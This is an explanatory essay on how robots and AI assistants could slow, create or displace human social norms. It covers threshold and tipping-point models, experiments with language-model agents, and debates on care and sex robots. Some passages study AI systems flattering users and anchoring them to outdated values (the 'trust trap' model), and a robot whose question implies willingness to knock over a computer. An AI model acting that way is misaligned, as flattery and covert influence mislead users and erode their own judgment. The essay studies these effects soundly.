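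If the robots follow the new norm instead, they count toward the threshold, and only (θ − r)/(1 − r) of people, or 37.5%, need to follow it. Updating the robots would therefore change the required share of people by 25 percentage points in this example, which gives considerable influence to whoever writes the update.

People may pay less attention to a robot than to a person. Suppose each robot act counts for a fraction c of a human act, and robots that follow the old norm make up a share r of the group. If change would require a share θ of people to follow the new norm without robots, it requires θ(1 + cr/(1 − r)) with them. With θ = 0.5, c = 0.25 and r = 0.2, this is about 53%.

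| Robots' share of conduct (r) | Robots show old norm | Robots show old norm, each act counts a quarter | Robots show new norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 52.6% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 53.1% | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 58.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 62.5% | 0% |

*Share of human conduct that must follow the new norm before people adopt it, for θ = 0.5.*

How much people discount robots' conduct matters a great deal. If people give a robot's conduct a quarter of the weight they give a person's, robots block the change only if they supply more than 80% of the conduct that people see.

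The table assumes that everyone has the same threshold, but in practice some people will drop a norm on their own, and others will wait until nearly everyone else has. Change then builds on itself because, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes, how common a norm is strongly affects whether more people adopt it. Under these conditions, even one robot that follows the old norm can slow the change.

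Suppose ten office workers differ in how readily they would give up handshakes. One stops without any encouragement. The next stops once 10% of the people in the office have stopped, the next once 20% have, and so on up to 90%. The first worker makes up 10% of the office, so the second stops too, and eventually all ten do. If the office adds one robot that always shakes hands, and people count it as a colleague, the first worker is only one of eleven, or about 9%. That is below the second worker's 10% threshold, so nobody else stops.

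A small change to the thresholds can alter the outcome. If two workers stop unprompted and the other workers' thresholds run from 10% to 80%, every worker eventually stops despite the robot. So the number of robots alone isn't enough to predict whether they will delay a change slightly, stop it or make no difference.

### Tipping points in experiments

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different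 name.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants used the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, a majority of the other participants adopted it every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

These results are consistent with each person having a threshold of about one half. The participants behaved roughly as if each chose the name that had worked best over their last dozen or so encounters, which means switching once about half of those encounters involved the new name. Because pairing was random, some people met the new name more often than others. If 25% of encounters involve the new name, about 1.4% of people will have met it in at least seven of their last twelve encounters. They switch, the new name becomes more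 common, and others follow. At 20%, only about 0.4% of people will have met it that often, and the process tends to die out.

Robots that always use the old name would make it harder for a committed minority to establish a new one. In a group of 24 people, six who are committed to the new name make up 25%, which was enough in the experiment. Adding six of these robots would cut the minority's share to 20%, and the largest minority that failed in the experiment was 21%. If eight of the 24 people were committed, their share would be back above 25%, but even that might not be enough, because the robots, unlike ordinary participants, would never switch to the new name.

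Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure. Their participants had only a financial reason to keep the old name, whereas people often care about their customs. When the researchers added a bias toward the established convention to their computer model, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger. Andreoni and colleagues showed in 2021 that a population's measurable features predict its tipping point, according to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026). The share of robots in a population would be another such feature.

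In a later study, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), mixed groups of 24, made up of people and language-model agents, described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. After each round, both partners saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. At the end, the researchers measured how similar the descriptions had become across the whole group.

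When agents made up 12.5% of a group, agreement was 8% higher than in all-human groups. It was 23% lower when agents made up a third of the group and 14.5% lower when they made up half. At 75%, agreement was high again, but the people had moved toward the agents' way of describing the shape. Agent-led groups listed triangles and squares, while human-led groups used phrases such as "a sitting rabbit". People in groups with many agents were also less satisfied with the description they had settled on.

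In one variation relevant to robots with fixed habits, the researchers instructed the agents to stick more closely to their own descriptions, in groups where agents made up a third of the members. Agreement fell by a further 9.6%, and the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions more than doubled relative to their influence on the wording.

Chen and colleagues also provide some evidence on how much people discount machines. After the game, participants reviewed nine exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's wording. Other things equal, willingness was about 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI. In groups that were 75% agents, the difference reversed, though each of those groups had only six people. People can nearly always tell that a robot is a machine,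 so they probably discount it somewhat, but these ratings can't be converted into a value of c.

The experiment involved text, and it tested how groups form a convention, not how they abandon one. Research on groups made up entirely of language models has the same gap. In one run in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents among 24 overturned an established convention after 162 interactions. That share matches the 25% in the human experiment, but the group included no people, and the committed agents were pushing for change. None of these experiments tested a group of people trying to abandon an old norm while machines kept following it.

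Machines can also speed up change. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, gave five language models the same choices people had faced in two earlier experiments, one about supporting energy policies and the other about switching to a new messaging app. The models generally required fewer existing adopters than people did before adopting. The researchers then simulated how the policies and apps would spread through 18 real social networks. With GPT-3.5 agents in 20% of the positions, policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in all-human networks, and apps gained 2.22 times as many users.

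Robots built on such models might therefore drop an old norm early, which would put them in the last column of the table above. But the simulations assume that people give a machine's choice the same weight as a person's, and Feng and colleagues point out that people may discount it. The underlying model's low threshold also makes no difference if the robot's maker has fixed its norm catalogue.

People may also be selective about which machine behaviour they copy. In simulations in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), mixed populations kept useful strategies discovered by machines if learners copied successful members, but not if they copied members at random. An outdated greeting brings no obvious success, so selective learners might ignore it. But people follow conventions to match what others do, so a person who wrongly thinks the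 old greeting is common has a reason to use it.

### A model of personal assistants and changing values

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model how machines could slow social change even if no one tracks how many others follow a norm. Their model covers personal AI assistants, not robots. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and uses it to influence the user. Because the record is partly out of date, the assistant pulls the user back toward their earlier values.

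The model represents values as points in a space with many dimensions:

- V is what the user values now.
- M is the assistant's record of what the user values.
- E is the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best under current social conditions.

At each step, the assistant revises its record by the rule

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

where λ is the assistant's learning rate. This is the same kind of running average as in the earlier model of a robot that watches people. The user's values change by

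V(t + 1) = V(t) + exploration + s(N − V) + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Exploration is a small random change. N is the average of the values held by the user's neighbours in a social network, and s is how strongly those neighbours influence him. The weight w is how quickly he learns from experience which values fit current conditions, and α is the weight of the assistant's influence. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this isn't the term's usual meaning.

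Now suppose the environment drifts in one direction at a constant speed v, and leave out exploration and social influence. After a while the user and the record both move at speed v, each some distance behind. For the record to move at speed v, it must trail the user by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the user back with a force of αv/λ. For the user to move at speed v anyway, his learning has to supply v plus that force, so

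w × lag = v + αv/λ, or lag = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Tomašev and colleagues write the same result as (α + λ)v/(λw). They derived their theoretical results with Google's Gemini model and then verified them, and this one is correct.

With v = 0.01, w = 0.1, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the lag is 0.5, compared with 0.1 without the assistant, so the user is 50 steps behind the current norm instead of 10. The extra lag depends on the ratio α/λ, so a persuasive assistant (high α) adds little lag if it learns quickly enough (high λ). At the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, and the assistant doubles the lag.

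The simulations put back what the formula leaves out. By default they follow 1,000 users with an assistant each, in a space of 60 dimensions, for 10,000 steps. They produced several findings:

- As α rose, users fell further behind a drifting environment and got less benefit from their values.
- After a sudden change in the environment, users took longer to recover when α was higher. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.
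- In one run of 150 steps with an extreme change, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed badly adapted. They also kept using their assistants heavily.

Tomašev and colleagues call this last pattern a trust trap. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record differs from their values. If the user and the assistant are out of date in the same way, the user notices nothing wrong. Flattery makes this worse by hiding any difference between them.

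The researchers describe these results as value lock-in, which means that a group's values become so entrenched that they can hardly change any more. That term seems too strong for the basic model, because their own proof of stability implies that users always catch up eventually after a single change in the environment, provided that λ and w are above zero. With the numbers above, a user would close 90% of the gap in about 134 steps, compared with 23 without the assistant.

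The effect is worse if nobody updates the robot's catalogue, because then λ = 0 and M never moves. After a single change, the user settles between the old values and the new ones, and a share α/(α + w) of the gap remains permanently. With α = 0.2 and w = 0.1, that share is two thirds. Updating the catalogue at all therefore matters more than updating it quickly.

One extension of the model lets people change the environment as well as adapt to it. Institutions move toward the average of what people value at a rate κ. Since people lag behind, they hold the institutions back, and the whole society changes at a speed of

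v₀ / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

where v₀ is the speed at which outside forces, such as new technology, would otherwise push it. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". With κ = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, the society moves at 67% of v₀ without assistants and 29% with them.

It is unclear how much of this applies to social norms, which depend on what people believe about each other. Users in the basic model adjust to an environment that exists independently of them. The researchers prove that if everyone faces the same environment, social influence does not affect how the average user changes over time, whatever the network. The version with double stagnation is closer to how norms work, because what people value in turn affects the conditions they face.

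The model also does not establish how large α is. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that AI can influence people, including a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. But the AI in that experiment argued against what people already believed, so the result shows that AI can change people's views, not that it anchors people to their past. The model assumes that everyone has an assistant and that the environment always moves in a good direction, and its designers list both assumptions among its limitations.

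The researchers suggest that an assistant should reduce its influence and learn faster whenever its user falls behind. In their simulations, the assistant had to do both, because one that only reduced its influence kept its old record and later pulled the user back. A real assistant or robot would first need to detect that its user was behind, and the researchers concede that it would have to rely on indirect signs.

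### Feedback loops and value lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that machines that keep learning can also entrench beliefs. A language model learns opinions from its users and repeats them. The users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next version of the model learns from these more confident users.

Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person gets a new, imprecise measurement at every step. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result, and people combine the announcement with their own measurements. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight a, and each person gives the AI's announcement a weight h, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People don't realise the announcement already includes their own earlier estimates,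 so they count the same evidence twice.

If (N − 1)ah is less than 1, double-counted evidence fades with each trip around the loop, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above 1, the old evidence grows with each trip. Confidence then rises exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so chance errors in the first few measurements dominate permanently. With 100 people and one AI, this happens when the weights a and h are both just over 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group gets larger, so a large group doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

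The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent began with an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as population decline or the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In every round, the agents consulted a supposed expert, played by the same model, which only summarised the agents' own opinions. In the run about Ginsburg, opinions started out in two camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. The simulation shows how the loop could work, but the researchers set how much the agents trusted the expert, and it is uncertain whether real people would trust it as much.

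They looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They report that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower. In some cases the range grew over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new release can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. A narrower range of concepts in people's requests also doesn't show that their values have become harder to change.

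ProgressGym, which Qiu and another group of colleagues published in 2024, aimed to help AI systems keep up with moral progress instead of preserving the values of the time when they were trained. Its designers trained language models on texts from different periods between the 13th and 21st centuries, so that researchers could test methods on past changes in values. The tests measure how well a method follows changing values, predicts where they will go next, and manages the loop in which people and machines influence each other. Prediction would be risky for a robot's manners, because a robot that extended the 2020 trend away from shaking hands would have given up the handshake permanently.

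The loop only partly applies to robots. A robot with a fixed catalogue learns nothing from people, so it can't amplify their beliefs. It acts more like the committed minority in the tipping-point experiment, except that it keeps to the old convention. A robot that learns by watching can create a loop, because it may count handshakes it prompted as evidence for the custom. If visitors also take the robot's conduct as evidence, both count the same evidence twice. When a manufacturer pools what all its robots observe, the loop can extend to places that have little else in common.

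But chatbots and robots influence people differently. A chatbot states its opinion on population decline to someone who has asked for it. A robot at a front desk mostly acts, and a visitor may not think of its handshake as an opinion. That could make the visitor less likely to defer to the robot or less likely to notice its influence, and studies of persuasion by chatbots can't settle which.

### Are there enough robots to matter?

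In the threshold model, robots that follow an old norm barely slow change in society at large, because most people see far more human conduct than robot conduct. If one act in a thousand comes from a robot, the share of human acts that follow the new norm has to reach 50.05% instead of 50%, a difference too small for anyone to notice.

The total number of robots in a country is a poor guide, though, because r is the robots' share of what one person sees in one kind of situation, which can differ greatly between settings. If one in fifty cars passing a crossing is a robotaxi, r is 2% for norms about giving way to pedestrians, and the requirement rises to 51%. Delivery robots on a pavement would have a similarly small effect on how people pass each other unless they made up a large part of the traffic. A visitor to an office who meets one robot and three members of staff gets a quarter of her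 greetings from the robot, which raises the requirement to 67% if she gives them full weight. But the robot's share shrinks if she also counts the many greetings she has seen elsewhere that week.

The share could be highest for someone who lives alone with a home robot or spends most of the day with one in a care home, and r might then exceed one half. The robot could preserve old manners for that person long after others have dropped them, though it would do little to slow the change elsewhere. Robots could also affect newcomers, such as new employees or recent immigrants, who have seen few local examples and may get one of their first from a robot.

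A small share of robots could also matter when a change is close to its tipping point. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola says that a minority of 24% sees very little effect and can't tell how close it is. Its members often give up. A few robots, like a few stubborn colleagues, could lead such a group to give up by making the old norm look slightly more common.

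## How the presence of robots creates and displaces norms

A robot can create a social norm even if it has no stored list of norms and nobody designed it to follow any. For example, a household that buys a robot vacuum cleaner soon learns that socks jam it, and within weeks its members may expect one another to pick their socks up off the floor.

Technologically induced norm change occurs when a norm arises, disappears or changes because a technology is present and in use. This happens when enough people gain or lose the expectations behind a norm, or the preference to conform to it, and would not have done so without the technology. The last condition rules out coincidences. For example, some firms already had robots at their front desks when people stopped shaking hands in 2020, but COVID-19 caused that change and would have done so without the robots.

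The definition covers three kinds of change:

- People develop a handling norm, a norm about how to use or treat the robot. For example, nurses may come to expect each other not to leave a patient alone with the ward's robot for long.
- A norm between people changes. Someone who gives a robot orders all day might become curt with colleagues, and if many people do so, they may stop expecting a "please" from each other. This carrying over of habits from machines to people is called spillover.
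- A role norm changes, meaning a norm about who or what may do a job. People who thought that only a person could look after the sick may come to accept a machine.

Critics of social robots worry mostly about role norms and norms between people. Handling norms are easier to predict and observe, but they can lead to the other two kinds. For example, once nurses agree that ten minutes alone with the robot is fine, they have partly accepted it as a carer.

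### From the pistol to the end of the duel

Social robots are too new to have a long record of changing norms, so philosophers look to older technologies. One case is the duel, as retold by Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, a paper by nine philosophers that include Steinert. When someone insulted a British gentleman or accused him of theft, he could defend his honour by fighting a duel. By the middle of the nineteenth century this custom had died out in Britain, and the paper suggests that pistols contributed:

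1. For most of the period from the 16th to the 18th century, duellists fought with swords, which aristocrats owned and had learned to use in their youth.
2. During the 18th century they switched to pistols, partly because skill mattered less and the fight seemed fairer.
3. New customs grew up around the pistol. Few men carried one, so duellists had to fetch their weapons, and the delay gave tempers time to cool. Opponents agreed in advance how many shots to exchange. As pistols became more accurate, duellists stood further apart and discouraged the use of sights and rifled barrels. Fewer of them died.
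4. Men outside the aristocracy could get hold of a pistol more easily than a sword, and they needed no fencing lessons. Businessmen and tradesmen began to duel too.
5. Aristocrats had valued the duel because it was exclusive. Once tradesmen fought duels, winning one no longer earned a gentleman the same respect. Cartoonists mocked duellists, and people came to see the custom as vulgar or comical.

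Nobody adopted the pistol to abolish duelling. Hopster and colleagues treat it as one cause of the end of duelling, alongside others such as the popular press, and don't claim that it made that outcome inevitable.

The last two steps are disputed. Robert Shoemaker, the historian whose research provides most of the detail about pistols, rejects the claim that duelling declined because the middle class took it up. In his London records, the great majority of duellists were gentlemen both before 1724 and after 1775, although the share of other men rose. He thinks duelling declined because people came to expect a gentleman to be gentler and more self-controlled, and because lawsuits and newspaper statements offered better ways to defend a reputation. So there is good evidence that the pistol changed how men fought duels, but much less that it changed what they thought of duelling. Predictions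 about robots probably have the same weakness. One can predict with some confidence that nurses will develop customs for working with a robot, but not how those customs will affect people's idea of nursing.

### Six ways a robot can change norms

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six ways technology can change morality, defined as what people believe to be good or right and how they act on those beliefs. Two of the mechanisms concern decisions, three concern relationships, and one concerns perception. The paper also discusses ordinary social norms such as politeness.

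A technology can change norms by giving people new options. Mechanical ventilators allowed doctors to keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, which preserved organs for donation. Doctors and ethicists had to decide whether this was permissible, and they ended up with a new definition of death. A new option can also take away an excuse. Someone with only a landline didn't have to explain missing a friend's call when she was out, but someone with a mobile phone may have to explain why she didn't answer. Similarly, nobody now blames a daughter who lives far from her elderly father for not checking on him at night, but if most families had a robot that could do this, she might have to explain why she hadn't checked.

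A technology can also change how risky a decision is. By some estimates, effective contraception cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and sex before marriage lost much of its stigma. Some couples followed the new norm without using contraception, or their contraception failed, so more children were born outside marriage, and this became less shameful too. Robots could affect politeness in a similar way. People are polite partly because others may retaliate, and Danaher and Sætra note that anonymous comments on social media remove much of this risk. Someone who is rude to a robot doesn't face it either. Experiments are needed to find out whether this makes people ruder to each other.

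Robots can offer new kinds of relationships. People already talk to robots and become attached to them, and they have to decide how to treat them, including whether it is all right to hit one. Optimists think these relationships can be valuable in their own way, but Sætra has argued that love for a robot would be deficient because it would be based on control and convenience rather than mutual respect. If many people lived with robots as partners, governments might also have to rethink family policy.

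A technology can change burdens and expectations within existing relationships. On one account, washing machines and other household appliances gave women time for a career, and people then began to expect them to have one. On another, people began to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. A robot that keeps patients company might give nurses more time for each patient, or lead their manager to expect each nurse to look after more patients.

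Robots with cameras can also shift the balance of power, and how they shift it depends largely on who controls the recordings. States use cameras to watch citizens, who also use them to record police brutality. A companion robot's camera might show an old woman's children that she had skipped lunch, which she could once have kept to herself, and they might expect her to explain why. It could also help her prove that a carer had handled her roughly.

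Finally, a technology can change how people perceive each other. Sætra calls the tendency to see people as robot-like "robotomorphy", and compares it to how experiments on rats encouraged scientists to see humans as rat-like. People who think this way may treat any departure from machine-like rationality as a fault. Ward staff who are used to a robot that answers the same question ten times in the same friendly tone might start to judge a tired nurse by that standard.

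The six mechanisms work well as a checklist, and a single robot could trigger all of them. But they are of little use for prediction, because the same mechanism can explain opposite outcomes, as with the washing machine. Danaher and Sætra acknowledge that the effects are often hard to foresee, and they don't say which mechanism matters most.

### How the concept of care affects the outcome

A robot's effect on norms also depends on the concepts people apply to it. Nyholm describes conceptual disruption as a situation in which people have no concept for a thing, or must choose between two conflicting concepts that fit it about equally well. Sony's robot dog AIBO is an example. When Sony stopped supporting older models, some owners in Japan gave their dogs funerals. An owner who sees AIBO as an appliance will recycle it when it breaks, while one who sees it as a pet will mourn it, so they follow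 different norms for handling the same machine.

The concept of care is ambiguous. A machine could provide at least some care if care means feeding, washing and listening to a person. But if care also requires concern for what happens to that person, a machine without feelings can't provide any. Staff who think care requires this concern will find it harder to accept a robot as a carer than staff who don't.

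The influence can also run the other way. If managers and manufacturers keep using the phrase "care robot", staff may gradually adopt the less demanding concept. A care home could then keep its promise that every resident receives care every day, while residents saw fewer and fewer people. Because the wording of the norm would stay the same, a survey asking staff whether residents deserve daily care might miss the change in its meaning.

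### The nurse robot

It seems natural to think that a robot built to follow norms people value will help to preserve them. Coggins and Steinert disagree, and their main example is a robot that behaves like a nurse. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A hospital gives a robot the bedside norms of nurses, and the robot keeps them all. It respects patients' privacy, touches them only when appropriate, and talks to them clearly and kindly.
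2. The robot still can't do everything a nurse does, such as giving medicine, checking vital signs and dealing with emergencies.
3. Patients and staff therefore have to learn its limits.
4. Their adjustments become shared expectations, which are new norms.
5. By giving the robot a nurse's role, the hospital leads people to accept that machines may act as caregivers.
6. Some of these new norms may be worse than the old ones.

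If this is right, a robot can comply perfectly with norms and still change them, perhaps for the worse.

For the sake of discussion, the robot in this argument keeps every bedside norm, but in fact it keeps only the norms about manner. Nurses also expect each other to respond when a patient is in pain. A robot that only chats pleasantly with a patient who needs more painkillers breaks that norm. An engineer could therefore reply that the robot's list of norms was too narrow and that a better robot would fetch a nurse.

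The claim about the robot's limits describes robots in 2023, and it will become less true as they improve. Bedside monitors already check vital signs. But people won't necessarily find it easier to remember the limits of better robots. A patient who has watched a robot hand out the right tablets all week has little reason to suspect that it can't recognise a stroke.

People have to learn the robot's limits, just as patients already learn, with the help of uniforms and badges, that porters and volunteers can't give them drugs. A robot with a nurse's manner is more misleading, because it behaves like someone who can do things it can't. Designers could give it a plainer manner or, as Nyholm recommends for social robots, add a warning system that tells people what it can do. Forgetful patients would still need reminding, and Coggins and Steinert point out that nurses might spend so much time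 on this that the robot saves them none.

The argument that adjustments to the robot become norms is weaker for patients than for staff. A patient who asks the robot for painkillers has made a mistake but hasn't broken a norm, because knowing that a robot can't change a prescription is like knowing that a lift doesn't stop at the third floor. A norm is likely among nurses, who would probably criticise a colleague for leaving a confused patient alone with the robot.

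An arrangement that begins for practical reasons can last a long time. Hopster and colleagues describe research on the plough by the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after children, so in societies that used ploughs, men did most of the work in the fields. Where people traditionally farmed with ploughs rather than hoes and digging sticks, fewer women now have jobs, own firms or sit in parliament, even after the economists account for differences in income, religion and family structure. The effect is small, but the economists still found it after many checks. Customs that nurses develop around a robot could likewise outlast the reasons for them.

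The most doubtful step in the argument is from giving a robot a nurse's role to accepting machine care. A hospital that uses the robot shows that it permits machines to do some of a nurse's work, but people can permit something without thinking it good enough. Hospitals have vending machines, for example, and nobody concludes that patients don't need proper meals. Coggins and Steinert state the norm in two ways, first as saying that it is acceptable to let robots act as caregivers, and then that one *should* let a robot do a social task even though it can't do it as a human would. The second claim is much stronger and doesn't follow from the first.

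A staffing decision could turn "permitted" into "good enough". If the hospital cuts its night shift because the robot is there, new patients never experience a night with enough nurses. They then have nothing to compare the robot with, and a family that asks for a human nurse may seem to be demanding a luxury. The robot makes this decision easier, but managers still have to make it. One could test the argument by checking whether the hours nurses spend with each patient fall after a hospital introduces robots. If they don't, patients can still compare the two and are less likely to come to see the robot as a replacement.

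Unlike robots, nurses are answerable for what they do. Nyholm retells a hypothetical case in which a care robot gives an old woman the wrong advice about what to wear and she falls ill. Her family complains to the company, which points to small print saying that customers use the robot at their own risk. People who accept a robot as a carer may therefore give up the accountability they expected of anyone in that role, unless the law makes someone else responsible.

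Coggins and Steinert conclude that norm-compliant robots will almost certainly contribute to new norms, and that these *may* be worse. The near-certainty is reasonable if it covers small norms about handling robots, since people develop such norms around most machines they share. One could also defend the stronger claim that at least one new norm will almost certainly be worse. If robots led to 20 new norms and each had an independent 10% chance of being worse than the old one, the chance that at least one would be worse is about 88%. But these numbers are invented, and on average only two of the 20 norms would be worse, so the calculation doesn't show that robots do more harm than good. Coggins and Steinert support their view with examples and other scholars' warnings, which show that bad changes are possible but not how common they are.

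### Turkle's worry about care

Sherry Turkle has studied people's relationships with computers for decades. As Coggins and Steinert summarise her argument, people used to rely on each other for comfort and a sympathetic ear, and can now turn to companion robots and chatbots. She thinks that treating these exchanges as equivalent to attention from someone who really cares devalues the experience of care. It may also lead lonely people to believe that a robot is all they should expect, and so deprive them of the human contact they need.

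This argument is about role norms. A robot that comforted people very well would worry Turkle more than one that did it badly, because families would find it easier to stay away. Nyholm reports related concerns that robots could crowd out human relationships, and that old people with less human contact could suffer more stress and faster cognitive decline.

The best reply to Turkle is that she compares the robot with an attentive friend, whom many lonely people don't have. Their choice is between a robot and no company. They also needn't be confused about what the robot is. Children love cuddly toys without anyone calling it deception, and some people with dementia benefit from dolls that bring back memories of looking after a baby, though they may not always be able to tell pretence from reality. On this view, a robot that comforts someone at three in the morning takes nothing away from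 her, and she can still know that human company is better.

The reply is convincing if a person's situation is fixed, but the robot may change that situation. If a son visits his mother on Sundays because he can't bear to think of her alone, a robot may make him feel that he can skip a week, leaving her without a visitor on the one day she usually has one. Turkle's worry is therefore strongest where relatives or staff would otherwise have come. A care home could use robots only during the hours when no person would have been there anyway, although managers can change those hours too.

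### The symbolic argument about sex robots

Critics of sex robots make a claim about norms between people. They fear that the robots will weaken the norm that sex requires consent. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, thinks that many of their objections share the same structure:

1. Sex robots symbolically represent ethically problematic sexual norms.
2. If they do, then developing or using them will have bad consequences.
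3. So developing or using them will have bad consequences, and people should probably do something about it.

Sex robots have no experiences, so they are not victims themselves, but Sinziana Gutiu thinks they will distort how people understand consent, which would harm women. She expects most of them to look like a stereotype of the ideal woman and to be always available, so their users never have to ask for consent. This would undercut reforms such as those in some US states, where sex is permissible only if both people clearly signal that they agree. Gutiu thinks the robots may also make some users withdraw from other people. Kathleen Richardson, who campaigns against sex robots, argues that their makers model them on prostitution, in which only the client's wishes count. Gutiu prefers design rules to a ban, and suggests that people whose marriages end after a partner starts using a sex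 robot might be able to sue the manufacturer.

Danaher finds the first premise plausible but thinks designers could remove the bad symbolism, for instance by changing how the robots look and behave. He argues that the consequences are very hard to know before the robots exist, and that the call to do something doesn't follow from the premises. He proposes treating the development of sex robots as a social experiment, with ethical standards like those for medical trials. One difficulty is that a change in consent norms would affect people who, unlike patients in a trial, never agreed to take part.

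Designers may find it hard to remove the symbolism from realistic female sex robots. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, finds a problem with each design. If the robot can refuse, some users will ignore the refusal, and what they do will represent rape. If it always consents, it may express the idea that women are always available. If it does neither, the act may represent sex without consent. Sparrow argues that making robots for people who want to act out rape would be wrong even if it didn't affect how they treat women, because acting out rape expresses disrespect for women and enjoying it shows a defect of character. He is less certain about robots that can't refuse. Nobody thinks a plain sex toy has to consent, so the answer depends on whether a robot shaped like a woman represents one.

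Sparrow gives good reasons to doubt that redesign will be enough, at least for realistic robots. But an act can express contempt without changing a norm. Sex with a robot usually happens in private, so other people can't draw conclusions from it as they might from a front-desk robot's handshake. Advertisements, films and news reports about sex robots could influence people who never meet one, and Sparrow observes that lifelike sex dolls already have a cultural importance far greater than their numbers. This suggests that regulating how companies market the robots could matter as much as regulating their design.

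The argument also doesn't support opposing every kind of sex robot. Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, in *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, argue that a general campaign would be hard to justify without a very conservative view of sexual ethics, which the campaigners themselves would probably reject. They accept that some concerns about how such robots develop are legitimate.

### When the new norm is better

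Technology sometimes improves how people treat each other. Danaher and Sætra describe research by the sociologist Stephen Barley on American car dealers. Before about 2000, customers had to visit a showroom, where salespeople often lied and pressed them to buy the same day. Once customers could compare prices online and negotiate by phone, they could hang up on anyone who was pushy, and the salespeople who sold cars this way became more honest.

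Many people dislike touching strangers but shake hands because others expect it. A front-desk robot without arms would have to greet visitors in some other way, such as a nod, and regular visitors might start nodding to each other too. In an office where staff take instructions from men more readily than from women, a company could challenge this habit by giving a feminine voice to the robot that issues instructions. Coggins and Steinert mention this possibility but warn that it might irritate people who don't realise that they treat women differently.

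Norms seem most likely to improve when people already think a practice is wrong but find it too hard to give up. Hopster and colleagues give the example of meat. Many people are troubled by factory farming but like the taste, and if laboratories could produce meat that was as good and as cheap, more of them might act on their convictions. Robots could have a similar effect on norms about dangerous or exhausting work. Many people are uneasy that carers injure their backs lifting patients, but they accept it because someone has to do the lifting. If robots could lift patients safely, people might come to think it unacceptable to ask a carer to do it alone.

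In the lifting example, people held the opinion before the robot arrived, and the robot only made it easier to act on. In the hospital that cuts its night shift, people might come to think machine care is good enough only after losing the alternative. One can therefore learn something about a new norm by asking whether people would have endorsed it beforehand. But some changes that now look like clear improvements would also fail this test. Most British gentlemen in 1750 would probably have opposed the end of duelling, and few people today would agree with them.

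## What studies show about robots shifting people's norms

Experiments can show, within limits, how often robots change norms and by how much. They can most easily show that a robot shifts one person's judgment or behavior. Showing that the shift lasts, or that it affects how the person treats other people, is harder. Showing that a group's norm has changed is harder still, because a social norm depends on what people believe about each other.

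### A robot that asks which computer to knock over

A robot can weaken a norm it is programmed never to break. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot knows two people called Sean. A robot with typical dialogue software asks "which one?" as soon as it detects the ambiguity, before it checks whether punching people is allowed. Listeners usually assume that a speaker asks only for information that affects what happens next, so the question suggests the robot is willing to punch at least one of them. If it later refuses to punch one Sean, it still hasn't ruled out punching the other.

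*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) tested whether such a question changes people's own views. The researchers recruited 60 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped two who failed an attention check. Everyone first watched a 15-second video in which a man asks Pepper, a humanoid robot, about an experiment that has been running all night on a computer in the room. They then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible the robot would think it was, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible).

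In a second video, 29 participants saw the man tell Pepper to knock over the computer and Pepper ask whether he meant the one on the left or the right. The other 29 saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

At the start, participants rated knocking over a computer as clearly wrong, at around 2 on average. Those who then heard Pepper ask which computer to knock over raised their ratings more than the control group did. The difference was about one standard deviation, and Jackson and Williams estimated a 95% probability that it was between 0.49 and 1.60. If the changes followed a bell curve, the average person who heard the question shifted more than about 85% of the controls. The data were about 310 times more probable if the exchange had an effect than if it had none (a Bayes factor of about 310). Participants' beliefs about the robot's own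 standards shifted by almost the same amount.

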